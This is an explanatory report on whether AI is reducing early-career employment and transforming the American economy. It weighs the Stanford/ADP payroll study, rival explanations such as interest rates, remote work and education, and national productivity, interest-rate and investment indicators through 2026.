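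To look for this pattern, they had a language model rate about 7,500 job titles for how much each relies on codified and tacit knowledge. Early-career employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, while employment among older workers grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. But the result for young workers is no longer statistically significant after controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation, so the codified-knowledge score may mostly identify jobs that need a degree.

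A simpler explanation is that any hiring slowdown, whatever its cause, hits young people hardest. A firm that needs fewer people can leave posts unfilled, which is cheaper and less painful than dismissing staff, and young people depend most on new posts.

AI could also create junior jobs, for example if it let a junior designer finish twice as many logos and customers wanted three times as many at the lower price.

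### From payroll records to a 19% gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records from the payroll company ADP, whose client firms employ over 26 million American workers. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that appear in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026. ADP matches each job title to a standard occupation. Job titles are missing for about 30% of workers, and the researchers fill in what they can from the same worker's other records.

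Each occupation then gets an exposure score from an earlier study by Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 rate the occupation's tasks. A task counts in full if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts as half if the model would need extra software to do so. The score measures AI's potential uses rather than its actual use.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues rank the occupations by score and divide them into fifths. Cleaners and warehouse labourers are in the least exposed fifth, nurses and shop assistants in the middle, and software developers and customer service representatives in the most exposed. The researchers then count the employees in each fifth and age group, and compare each count with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

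By June 2026, employment at ages 22 to 25 had fallen about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and risen about 10% in the other three. The gap is 19%, because employment in the more exposed group fell to 0.81 of its level relative to the other group (0.89 / 1.10).

Using a fixed set of firms prevents the count from changing just because ADP wins or loses a customer. But it leaves out firms that opened or closed, and firms that survive tend to grow faster. Employment in the sample rose 6.3% over the period, about twice as much as all American non-farm payrolls. The pattern is similar when the researchers let firms enter and leave the sample. The records still lean towards larger firms, so they could miss start-ups that hire the young people larger firms turn away.

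### Controlling for shocks to each firm

Young people in exposed occupations might simply work for firms that are doing badly. To check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compare workers inside the same firm, using the following model for each age group:

log(expected employment) = α(firm, exposure) + β(firm, month) + γ(exposure, month)

The α terms account for each firm's usual mix of occupations, and the β terms account for anything that affects the whole firm in a given month, such as a lost contract. γ measures the remaining change in exposed jobs relative to the least exposed jobs at the same firm. If a bank cuts junior posts by 10% in every occupation, γ does not change. If it cuts exposed posts by 15% and the least exposed by 5%, γ shows a relative fall of about 11%.

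With this control, early-career employment by June 2026 had fallen by about 7% in the most exposed fifth and about 11% in the next fifth, relative to the least exposed. Without it, the falls are 19 and 16 percentage points, but these figures cover a broader set of firms, because the within-firm method leaves out firms that lack early-career workers in some of the fifths. The control may remove some of AI's effect, since AI could shrink a whole firm, as when a call centre loses its clients to chatbots.

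The estimate for the most exposed fifth is also fragile. The first version of the study, in August 2025, put it at nearly 12 log points (roughly 11%). With improved data and another year added, the same method gives about 5 log points, which is not statistically significant. The estimate for the next fifth held up.

News coverage can compare figures from different methods. The Indian Express article *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* compares the 19% with 13% the year before, but only the 13% came from the within-firm method. On the raw measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

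### The Stanford dashboard

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab and ADP's research arm update the main results every month. The lab's note on data to April 2026 gives annual growth rates since November 2022, and compounding them over those 41 months gives the gaps in the last column:

| Workers | Most exposed fifth | Least exposed fifth | Gap by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22 to 25 | −3.8% a year | +2.0% a year | 18% |
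| All ages | +1.1% a year | +2.0% a year | 3% |

For the young workers, the calculation is

gap = 1 − (0.962 / 1.020)^(41/12) ≈ 0.18

This is close to the paper's 19%, but the dashboard compares the top and bottom fifths, while the paper compares the top two fifths with the other three. The bottom fifth also contains only 6.4% of the employees in the sample, against 38.3% in the top fifth.

The gap for all ages is small partly because early-career workers made up 7.4% of the sample in November 2022, so even a large change in their employment has little effect on the total.

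The lab finds that the pattern is much weaker at ages 26 to 34 and absent among older workers. In the paper's main sample, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths is 18 percentage points at ages 22 to 25, 5 points at 26 to 30 and about 1 point at 31 to 34. The last two gaps are not statistically significant.

Differences between individual occupations also follow the pattern the exposure scores would suggest. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* shows that employment fell sharply among the youngest software developers and customer service representatives, while it rose among older workers in both jobs. Employment trends vary little by age among stock clerks, whose work is less exposed. Employment has grown faster among young home health aides than among older ones.

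### Automating and assisting

AI that does a whole task should affect employment differently from AI that helps a person do it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues test this with Anthropic's data on how people use Claude, which separate automation (handing Claude a whole task) from augmentation (working on the task with Claude).

Early-career employment fell more in occupations where automation makes up a larger share of AI use. A one-standard-deviation rise in the automation score, roughly the difference between a typical occupation and a fairly high-scoring one, is associated with a 10% greater fall at ages 22 to 25. The fall is about 4% at ages 26 to 30, and the effect almost disappears by the forties. Augmentation has no clear relationship with early-career employment, but it is associated with gains of about 2% above age 40.

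The difference between automated and assisted occupations is some of the best evidence that AI is involved, because higher interest rates or weaker schooling would not obviously affect automated occupations more. But the usage data begin more than two years after ChatGPT's release, so the direction of causation is unclear. A firm that has already stopped hiring juniors may give AI the tasks they used to do. People may also hand whole tasks to AI mainly in routine work, which could have lost jobs for other reasons.

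South Korea has a similar pattern. IBTimes UK's *AI Job Shock Hits Young Workers First* reports Bank of Korea figures showing that people aged 15 to 29 held 285,000 fewer jobs in June 2026 than four years earlier. Industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 94% of the losses, while workers in their fifties gained 173,000 jobs in those industries. The effects were also stronger where firms used AI for automation. South Korea's shrinking young population would reduce youth employment anyway, but would not by itself concentrate the losses in exposed industries.

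### Testing the other explanations

Critics objected as soon as the first version of the study came out, as Fortune (2026) reported. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. They do test the main rivals, by asking how much of it remains when they compare occupations that are alike in some other respect:

| Compared with occupations that are alike in | Gap at ages 22 to 25, most against least exposed fifth |
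|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Whether people can do the job from home | 17.3 points |
| Share of job adverts that offer remote or hybrid work | 15.2 points |
| Share of graduates | 9.1 points |
| Interest rates, remote job adverts and graduates together | 8.0 points, not statistically significant |

**Interest rates.** The Federal Reserve started raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, and expensive borrowing discourages hiring. But the occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction jobs, tend to have low exposure to AI, and controlling for this sensitivity hardly changes the gap. The gap also kept growing long after rates peaked. However, the sensitivity scores come from data before 2020 and mainly reflect industries that make goods, so they may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected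 office work.

Overhiring by technology firms after the pandemic does not appear to explain most of the gap. These firms hired heavily in 2021 and then cut back, but in the sample that starts in 2021, leaving them out reduces the gap only from 19.3 points to 16.6. Leaving out computer occupations instead reduces it to 19.0. These small drops also count against blaming a 2022 change in American tax law that made software development more expensive. Other white-collar employers may have overhired too, so the test does not rule out overhiring completely.

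Remote work could make firms reluctant to hire beginners, who may learn less when their colleagues are at home. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Lambert and Schindler found that jobs exposed to AI had hired a smaller share of juniors, but that exposure to remote work could explain this.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reran Lambert and Schindler's analysis on ADP's records as closely as they could and got the opposite result. By 2025, a one standard deviation increase in AI exposure was associated with a 1.1 percentage point fall in the junior share of new hires since 2019. Accounting for remote work increased the fall to 1.5 points. They think the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job adverts, and judged seniority by role instead of age.

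The reply is weaker than it looks because, in the same analysis, more exposed occupations also had lower junior shares in 2018 than in 2019, by 0.4 points, which generative AI cannot have caused. By 2022, a year that was nearly over when ChatGPT was released, the fall was already 0.5 points, almost half of the fall by 2025. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, also found some evidence that unemployment in summer 2026 was linked to the availability of remote work. Firms that adopted remote work were more likely to adopt AI afterwards, which makes the effects of remote work and AI hard to separate.

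**Trends before ChatGPT.** Early-career workers in exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, because office work carried on while much other work stopped. By mid-2020, their position relative to those in the least exposed occupations had risen about 13 points. It has since fallen about 30 points, so about 13 points of the fall only reversed the pandemic gain.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a simple reversal should have stopped in late 2022, when the gap returned to its pre-pandemic level. Instead, the gap widened for more than three more years. This is a good argument against the whole decline being a return to normal, but some other lasting change, such as graduates leaving university knowing less, could produce the same pattern.

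Lee Tucker of the US Census Bureau used government records, which cover a much broader set of firms than ADP's. Klement reports in *Graduating in the age of AI* that Tucker found falling employment at ages 22 to 24 in the most exposed industries but no fall among experienced workers, which supports the age pattern. However, some of the trends had started in the pandemic, and according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, it is unclear from Tucker's adjusted estimates whether some of the hiring decline predates ChatGPT.

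With the broadest controls, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024, according to a February 2026 update on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's dashboard. The lab's researchers think other causes probably explain the earlier declines. That is plausible, because few firms could have reorganised their hiring around ChatGPT within months of its release.

**Education.** Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap, from 18 points to 9, more than any other control. The pandemic disrupted schools and universities, so recent graduates may be less well prepared. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge formal education teaches, so the control may also remove part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the two figures as the ends of a range. They also find declines in exposed occupations where few workers have degrees, which weak university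 teaching cannot explain.

### How far the gap extends beyond ADP's clients

The 19% figure should not be applied to all young Americans. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 percentage points in ADP's records but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The two sources agree closely within professional services, information and finance, at 23 and 21 points. They disagree most about education, health and public administration, where early-career employment in the most exposed jobs did better than in the least exposed jobs according to the survey, but slightly worse according to ADP.

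Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explain some of the difference between the survey and ADP's data. Counting respondents without weights raises the survey's gap from 2 to 5 points, which is still much smaller than ADP's.

Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, compared with earlier summers or with older graduates, even after including people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed. This is consistent with the payroll data, because someone who fails to get a job in marketing may take one in a hospital. Total employment at ages 22 to 25 in ADP's sample was only about 2% lower than in November 2022, since growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the losses. Graduates who switch fields may still earn less or lose the career they trained for, but both views expect this switching while strong AGI is absent.

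### Do firms that use AI hire fewer juniors?

Studies of exposure compare occupations, but a more direct test would compare firms that use AI with firms that don't. ADP hides its clients' names, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not match the firms to data on AI use and compared states instead. Early-career employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 19% in the states that use Claude most, and the fall was smallest in the states that use it least. But technology firms also cluster in certain states, so AI use may not be the reason.

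Two other teams studied individual firms and disagree about the role of AI, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at American firms that adopted AI, compared with firms that did not, while senior employment hardly changed. Firms were also removing tasks that AI can do from their adverts for junior jobs. It is hard to explain this change by interest rates, because they give a firm no reason to change what a junior does.

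Humlum and Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether firms encouraged staff to use AI. If AI were replacing beginners, the decline should be larger at firms that encourage its use.

Several explanations could reconcile the two studies. Employers' encouragement may be a poor measure of use, since people can use chatbots without it. Firms that do not use AI may still lose business to competitors that do, or may hold back on hiring because they expect to use it soon. American adopters may also have differed from other firms before they adopted AI. For example, a company that plans to cut costs might buy AI tools and freeze junior hiring at the same time, without one causing the other.

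Brynjolfsson and colleagues give similar reasons for caution about all studies that compare adopters with non-adopters. Despite these problems, the Danish result is evidence against the simple account that each firm replaces its own juniors with AI. ADP could help by matching its clients' payrolls to their AI spending and publishing only the averages.

AI has probably reduced early-career hiring in some exposed occupations, but by less than 19%. The estimates that control for shocks to each firm are roughly a third to two thirds as large as the raw ones, and controlling for education leaves about half of the gap. None of these estimates isolates the effect of AI, which could be smaller still. Brynjolfsson is more worried than before, and the Indian Express quotes him describing a labour market that is "quietly closing the on-ramp for people starting their careers".

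### Which age patterns would separate the two views

| Pattern in highly exposed occupations | View it would favour | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms hire fewer beginners, and little else changes | Neither | This is the current pattern |
| The decline reaches experienced workers | Transformative | Employment at ages 35 to 49 is up about 10% |
| More people lose or leave their jobs | Transformative | Separation rates have fallen since 2022 |
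| Pay falls | Transformative | Base pay differs little by exposure |
| The decline speeds up as AI improves | Transformative | It has continued at about the same pace |
| Junior hiring recovers while AI use grows | Normal-technology | No recovery yet |

Under the normal-technology view, AI takes over some routine tasks, firms pause junior hiring while they reorganise, and then they find new work for beginners. Under the transformative view, AI does junior tasks first and soon does the work of people with ten or twenty years' experience. Employment data would look similar under both views for the first few years.

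A decline in employment among older workers can be a delayed effect of weak hiring when they were younger. Someone who failed to get a first job as a programmer at 23 in 2023 is missing from the count of 26-year-old programmers in 2026. Weak junior hiring will therefore lower employment at ages 26 to 30, and later at 31 to 34, even if AI never improves again. This may already explain part of the weakness in those groups.

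The threshold proposed earlier, a 10% relative fall at ages 35 to 49, avoids the problem. The oldest workers who missed out on first jobs after ChatGPT's release will not turn 35 until about 2032, so a fall of that size before then would need another cause.

Separations would help confirm it. Employers can leave a junior post empty on a hunch that AI will soon do the work, but dismissing an experienced employee usually means they believe it can do the work now. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Hyman and colleagues, who found early, suggestive evidence in California of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees.

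Changes in pay can show whether AI is taking over the easy or the expert tasks in a job. Autor and Thompson argue that when technology removes an occupation's easy tasks, fewer people may work in it but they earn more, because the remaining work takes more skill, and that when it removes the expert tasks, pay falls. Falling pay for experienced workers would therefore suggest that AI is replacing their expertise. ADP's figures cover only base pay, so they would miss cuts to bonuses or share awards.

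There is no sign yet of employment falling faster as AI improves. The gap of 15% in July 2025 amounts to a relative fall of about 6% a year since November 2022. The increase from 15% to 19% by June 2026 amounts to about 5% a year, even though AI capabilities rose quickly over that last year. This is only slight evidence against the transformative view, because the figures are rounded and firms take time to react.

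A recovery in junior hiring should also be defined precisely, as a rise in employment in exposed jobs, because the gap between the most and least exposed jobs can shrink without one. Over the latest year that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports, early-career women's employment fell 5.4% in the most exposed fifth of jobs and 3.6% in the least exposed fifth. That gap is much smaller than the average since 2022, but only because employment in the least exposed jobs fell too. The gap could also shrink if AI became good at tasks that GPT-4 could not do, since the exposure scores would still class jobs that rely on those tasks as safe.

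Readers who follow the dashboard should also keep copies of its figures, because it covers only the latest five years and the window moves forward each month. Unless the lab changes its method, November 2022 will drop out of the window in late 2027, and the dashboard will no longer allow a comparison with the months before ChatGPT.

Here is how the possible outcomes might change a forecast by the end of 2030. A spread to experienced workers means meeting the earlier threshold for ages 35 to 49. A junior recovery, proposed here, means that early-career employment in the two most exposed fifths returns to its November 2022 level while the share of firms using AI keeps rising, with no spread to experienced workers. The probabilities are invented, and confidence in the transformative view starts at 20% as before:

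| Outcome by the end of 2030 | Chance under the transformative view | Chance under the normal-technology view | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decline spreads to experienced workers | 50% | 10% | 56% |
| Neither a spread nor a recovery | 35% | 50% | 15% |
| Junior employment recovers | 15% | 40% | 9% |

Given the 15% in the middle row, another few years of weak junior hiring should not alarm a forecaster much, though they would be hard for graduates. A ministry has less reason to wait before acting, because helping young people find a first job is useful whether AI, remote work or the pandemic made those jobs scarce.

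## Looking for effects in total employment, productivity and growth

If AI transforms the economy, it must eventually change national employment, output per hour and the growth rate of total output. By early December 2026, none of these had clearly moved outside its usual range in the United States. Both forecasts are consistent with that, so the useful questions are how large a change would have to be to show up in the data, and how long it would take to appear there.

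### The American job market in late 2026

Horsley (2026) reported in *Hiring jumps* that employers added 165,000 jobs in October and that unemployment fell to 4.1%. According to WPXI's *US likely added a solid 90,000 jobs in November* (2026), employers added an average of 86,000 jobs a month in the first ten months of 2026, up from 9,700 a month in 2025.

WPXI attributes the weak hiring of 2025 to uncertainty about tariffs, so it may not be an early sign of displacement by AI. The United States also needs fewer new jobs than it used to, because immigration has fallen and many baby boomers are retiring. Some economists think unemployment would now hold steady with almost no job growth. The unemployment rate and the share of people in work are therefore better guides than the monthly count of new jobs.

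Building data centres for AI is also creating jobs. Factories and construction firms cut staff in 2025 but together added 196,000 jobs by October 2026, or 23% of all new jobs. WPXI attributes part of this growth to the building boom. Such jobs can hide losses elsewhere, and many will end when construction finishes. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that employment has fallen over the year in professional and business services, which include many office jobs highly exposed to AI.

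Xinhua also reports that employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November, 6% more than a year earlier. Such announcements are poor evidence of AI's effect on jobs, even when companies blame AI for the cuts. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research brief, notes that some companies seem to be reversing pandemic overhiring or freeing up cash to invest in AI.

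### Comparing exposed and less exposed workers

Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale University looked for signs that Americans were leaving the occupations most exposed to AI. They tracked the occupational mix, the share of workers in each occupation, for 33 months after ChatGPT's release. They explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that large-scale automation should reduce the number of people in the jobs at greatest risk.

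NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?* reports that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI hardly moved, and that exposure did not rise among the unemployed. TechRepublic's *Study* quotes the lab's conclusion that there had been no "discernible disruption" and its point that technology has usually taken decades to disrupt workplaces.

Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, which could mask an effect. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that Gimbel, Kendall and Nunn adjusted for underlying differences in a 2026 follow-up for the Budget Lab and again found no relationship between exposure and total employment. Eckhardt and Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, also found no aggregate effect in 2025. In SIEPR's update of their figures, unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed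 fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed, which suggests a generally weaker job market.

However, the government's household survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job appears in neither group. Figures of this kind therefore miss some beginners, the people AI is most likely to have affected so far.

Recent graduates' unemployment reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, according to SIEPR. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is probably not the cause, because unemployment also rose among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to hold jobs exposed to AI. A New York Fed analysis, reported in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), also found that AI did not explain the rise and pointed to remote work instead. Fairlie and Wu's finding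 of no significant rise in summer 2026 is further evidence against AI as the cause. The institute's argument would be stronger if it showed that unemployment had risen equally in both groups, since a weak economy could have hurt both while AI raised graduates' unemployment further.

Johnston and Makridis (2026) find in *AI, Output, and Employment* that AI has raised employment. They used government records covering nearly all American employers to compare industries and states that differ in their exposure to AI. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised output by 7%. Employment rose by 4% where AI probably needs a person to work with it, and did not change significantly where AI can do the task alone.

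The effects began in 2021, before ChatGPT, which gives some reason to doubt that AI caused them. Johnston and Makridis link the timing to the arrival of AI tools for businesses, but demand was also shifting sharply between industries after the pandemic. Their comparisons across states and industries remove some of these shocks, but not necessarily all. The method also compares places more exposed to AI with less exposed ones, so it cannot show whether AI raised the national total or moved jobs between places.

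Only 5% of firms told the Census Bureau that AI had affected their employment, and equal numbers reported gains and losses, according to SIEPR. SIEPR also cites a study in which firms that bought AI grew their workforce by 10% over two years, though growing firms may be more willing to buy it.

### How a real effect disappears in a national total

Early-career workers made up 7.4% of the ADP payroll sample in November 2022. If they were spread across occupations like everyone else, about two thirds of them, or 4.9% of the sample, worked in the two most exposed fifths. Suppose that AI caused the entire 19% employment gap described in the previous section. Total employment would be lower by

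7.4% × 66% × 19% ≈ 0.9%

Of about 160 million American payroll jobs, that is roughly 1.5 million over 43 months, or 35,000 a month. AskTraders' *US Jobs Report Preview* (2026) reports that the government revised its September job count by 31,000 and that October's figure beat forecasts by 100,000. A loss of 35,000 a month would be very hard to see in such data.

The true effect on total employment is probably much smaller, because AI may have caused only part of the gap and many young people found other work. In the sample, total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by about 2%, which equals only 0.15% of all jobs in the sample.

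Even very large displacement can leave unemployment low if it happens slowly. In Goldman Sachs' *How will AI impact the labor market*, the economist Joseph Briggs forecasts that AI will displace 9% of workers, about 15 million people, over ten years. He expects this to raise unemployment by less than one percentage point in any year. A simple formula explains why:

extra unemployment = share of workers displaced per year × years they take to find work

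If 0.9% of workers lose their jobs each year and take six months to find another, extra unemployment is only 0.45 points. If the same displacement took two years instead of ten, it would be 2.25 points. Extra unemployment would also triple if people took 18 months to find work instead of six. A national unemployment rate therefore reveals little about how many jobs AI has eliminated, but it is a fairly good check on whether displaced people can still find others. (People who give up looking drop out of the unemployment rate, so the share of people in work is safer.)

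### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Economists have also asked what the whole economy would look like as it approached a transformation. In 2021 the Nobel laureate William Nordhaus proposed six tests for an "economic singularity", a point after which improvements in computing and AI make growth accelerate rapidly. He concluded that it was not near. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Transformation Tracker* (2026) uses three of his tests:

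| Nordhaus's test | Does the tracker use it? |
|---|---|
| Capital can readily replace labour | No, because estimates are hard to keep current and to interpret |
| Productivity growth rises | Yes |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes |
| Capital grows faster than output | No, because the ratio could eventually fall |
| Computers and software make up more of all capital | Yes |
| More productivity growth goes unrecorded in official accounts | No, because nobody measures it regularly |

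The first test matters most in theory. Two facts have held fairly well in industrial economies: income per person grows at a roughly constant rate, and workers receive a roughly constant share of income. Both depend on machines needing people to be useful. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, show how both would break if machines could replace people entirely. In the simplest case,

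output = A × K + B × L

where K is the amount of capital, L is the number of workers, and A and B are how much each produces. Start with 40 units of output from capital and 60 from labour, so that workers receive 60% of income. If capital doubles, output rises to 140 and workers' share falls to 43%. If it doubles again, output is 220 and their share is 27%. Capital can build more capital, so growth no longer waits for more or better workers.

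Land and other natural resources would slow this down but might not stop it. In another version of the model, long-run growth is

growth = g ÷ (1 − s)

where g is the rate of technological progress and s is the share of income that goes to everything except the factors in fixed supply. If labour is fixed and capital receives 33% of income, technological progress of 1% a year produces growth of 1.5%. If machines take over all work and only land, with 5% of income, remains fixed, the same progress produces growth of 20%. Trammell and Korinek do not estimate how likely this is.

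They also find that automating research alone has less certain effects than automating production. Growth might still be limited by the research process, or by work that machines cannot do. A forecaster could therefore see strong evidence of automated research years before these national measures changed.

### Twelve indicators and a statistical rule

The Transformation Tracker looks for direct signs of such a change in twelve American data series. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated them as follows on 1 July 2026:

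| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Contradictory | None |
| Neutral | Growth in output, in labour productivity, in total factor productivity and in energy use; capital's share of spending on electronics; the highest such share in any industry |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research assets; growth in electricity generation |
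| Strong | Capital's share of national income; software and research as a share of business assets |

The two measures of capital's share of spending cover the whole supply chain. When someone buys a phone, part of the price pays the phone maker's workers, part pays its suppliers' workers, and so on. The rest goes to owners of capital. A share of 100% would mean that machines were making electronics, and the machines that make them, without paid human labour. These measures come closest to measuring the robot economy described in *AI 2027*, and neither is rising.

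The lab's June research note listed seven indicators with no evidence, three with mild evidence and two with strong evidence as of May. By July the counts were six, four and two. A net shift of one indicator is unremarkable, because the lab updates the data monthly and an indicator near a cut-off can easily cross it.

The cut-offs come from a statistical test, which works as follows:

1. The lab arranges each series so that a rise points towards transformation. It converts each share, s, to log(s / (1 − s)), which has no upper or lower limit.
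2. It fits a straight trend to data up to 2019, usually from 1997, and allows good or bad spells to last for several periods.
3. It simulates many alternative histories from that trend and fits the trend again to each, to allow for error in estimating it.
4. It then simulates the years after 2019 as if the trend had gone flat in 2010.
5. It compares the latest one-year average with these simulations. A value at or above the 95th percentile is strong evidence, the 80th to 95th is mild, and the 20th or below is contradictory.

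Six of the twelve indicators have reached at least the mild category. If nothing had changed since 2010 and the indicators were independent, about 2.4 would do so by chance, and six would do so only about 2% of the time. But the indicators overlap, since two of them measure software, and something had certainly changed since 2010 for the two rated strong.

### Strong ratings for old trends

Capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets were both rising long before modern AI. In its own notes, the lab says each "continues its historical upward trend". Step 4 uses a continuing trend as evidence.

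In an invented example, a share has risen by 0.3 percentage points a year since 1997, with random deviations of typically 2 points. In 2026 it is 4.8 points above its 2010 level, or 2.4 standard deviations, so its rating is strong. (This ignores the conversion in step 1 and errors in the trend.) It would have passed the 95th percentile in 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released. If the test instead compared the share with its old trend extended to 2026, the share would be exactly on trend and its rating would be neutral.

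The lab chose this rule so that the persistence of a trend counts as evidence, and so that a series that fell before 2019 has to recover properly before it gets a high rating. This is reasonable if transformation is the last stage of a change that computers began decades ago. Also, the theory requires a shift of income from workers to capital, whatever started the shift.

But the strong ratings do little to show which view is right. Someone who expected AI to be a normal technology in 2019 would also have expected businesses to keep buying more software. Capital's share can rise for other reasons, such as less competition between firms. If a continued rise is 90% likely under both views, seeing one should not make a forecaster favour either. Without these two indicators, four of the remaining ten reach the mild category, which would happen by chance about 12% of the time if the indicators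 were independent.

A break above the old trend would be more informative. The lab could report a second rating for each indicator that extends the trend forward instead of flattening it in 2010. Evidence linking AI to the change would also help. Johnston and Makridis's results suggest that AI has reduced labour's share of income, and Makridis and Johnston find that most of the extra revenue has gone to profits, according to ProMarket. If that continued as AI spread, the capital share should start to rise faster than before.

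### What interest rates can reveal about expectations

Most national statistics describe the past, but investors act on what they expect. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save today, so borrowers must offer more interest. Chow and colleagues formalised this argument in 2025, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes. In a simple version without uncertainty,

real interest rate = impatience + η × expected growth

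where η measures how strongly people prefer to spread their consumption evenly over time. With impatience of 1% and η of 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and expected growth of 10% gives 11%. The lab uses the yield on ten-year, inflation-protected government bonds, which it describes as elevated but not decisively outside its historical range.

A small rise in safe interest rates does not necessarily mean that investors reject the transformative view. In Wachter and Wachter's (2026) model, described in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, expected long-term growth rises to about 7% a year, but the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point because the growth is so uncertain. Investors accept a modest yield on safe bonds because the bonds are most valuable to them if the boom never comes. The extra return they demand on shares rises more,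 by about 3 percentage points.

A half-point rise is easy to confuse with ordinary movements in interest rates. AskTraders gives the Federal Reserve's target range as 3.75% to 4.00% in December 2026, and economists quoted by WPXI expected it to raise rates again to control inflation. Heavy borrowing to build data centres could also push up real rates, whether or not the data centres pay off. The mild rating therefore at best slightly supports the transformative view, and the lack of a large rise is weak evidence against it.

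### Inferring expectations from AI investment

Wachter and Wachter also work backwards from what companies spend. Total capital investment by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, and Wachter and Wachter give a forecast of $755 billion for 2026. The 2026 figure equals 2.4% of American GDP, compared with a peak of about 1.5% for telecommunications in the late 1990s, though the companies' figures include spending abroad.

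In their model, the amount of capital a company wants is proportional to its productivity. A surge in investment therefore implies that the company expects its productivity to jump, if it is competently trying to make a profit. Productivity in the AI sector would have to rise by a factor of about 2.7 to justify the spending projected for 2027.

That single jump would add about 5 percentage points to American GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then allow for two more possible jumps of the same size, each with a 50% probability. That gives a 25% chance of no further jump, 50% of one and 25% of two. At the top of their range, AI adds 58 points to GDP by 2030 and makes up 39% of the economy.

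The first figure is based on investment data and the last mostly on an assumption. Wachter and Wachter chose 50% to represent maximum uncertainty, with company forecasts as a guide, so their model does not show that investors give explosive growth a one-in-four chance. The 2027 figure of $1.09 trillion is also their own estimate, since none of the five companies had issued formal guidance. Companies can also all make the same mistake, and a company might overspend because it fears losing customers to a rival more than wasting money.

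Adding 5 points over about four years is roughly 1.2% a year, which is a large effect for a new technology but consistent with the normal-technology view. Adding 58 points would take about 12% a year, too fast to fit that view. Present spending is consistent with either outcome. A sudden collapse in spending without a recession or a credit crisis would be more informative, because it would mean that the companies that know the most about AI had lowered their expectations.

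Investment in AI can also make the technology look more productive than it is. Building a data centre adds to GDP at once, even if nobody ever uses it. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that AI investment supplied about a fifth of America's 2.2% growth in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025. A forecaster looking for the effects of using AI should exclude that contribution.

### Why productivity booms are hard to recognise

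The American economy grew by about 2.5% a year over three years while employment growth slowed to almost nothing, according to San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026). Output that rises without more workers looks like what the transformative view predicts, but there are two ways to produce it:

growth in output per hour = growth in total factor productivity + α × growth in capital per hour

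Total factor productivity (TFP) measures how efficiently the economy uses workers and capital together. If capital's share of income, α, is one third and capital per hour grows by 3%, output per hour rises by 1% even if TFP doesn't change. Labour productivity has recently grown solidly and TFP only modestly, so much of the gain in labour productivity seems to come from extra capital.

Economists at the San Francisco Fed used a statistical model that sorts history into periods of high and low productivity growth. With data to the end of 2025, the model put the chance that the economy was in a high-growth period at 57% based on labour productivity, but only 21% based on total factor productivity (TFP).

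The two measures also diverged in 1996, early in the computer boom. The boom is now obvious in the model's results, partly because the model uses later data to estimate earlier years. When the economists ran the model on data only up to 1997, the results did not show with any certainty that a boom had begun. They used today's revised figures for that test, so forecasters in 1997, who had only the first estimates, knew even less.

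New technology can reduce measured productivity at first, as SIEPR points out. A firm that spends a year retraining staff and rebuilding its processes pays for the work immediately but sees the results later. A poor productivity figure could therefore mean either that AI is useless or that firms have started to reorganise around it.

The San Francisco Fed sees reason for "cautious optimism". Yet even a repeat of the 1990s productivity boom would favour the normal-technology view over the transformative one, because that boom came from a normal technology. Productivity grew roughly 3% a year in that period, and growth at that pace would show only that AI matters about as much as the internet did.

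### Which thresholds would matter, and when

Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, sorts forecasters partly by when they expect AI to do many work tasks reliably. The "alarmed" expect it within five to ten years, and the "patient" expect it to take more than ten. Neither timetable implies mass unemployment in 2026. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, whom Tawil places among the alarmed, predicts that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years, which is also consistent with little disruption at first.

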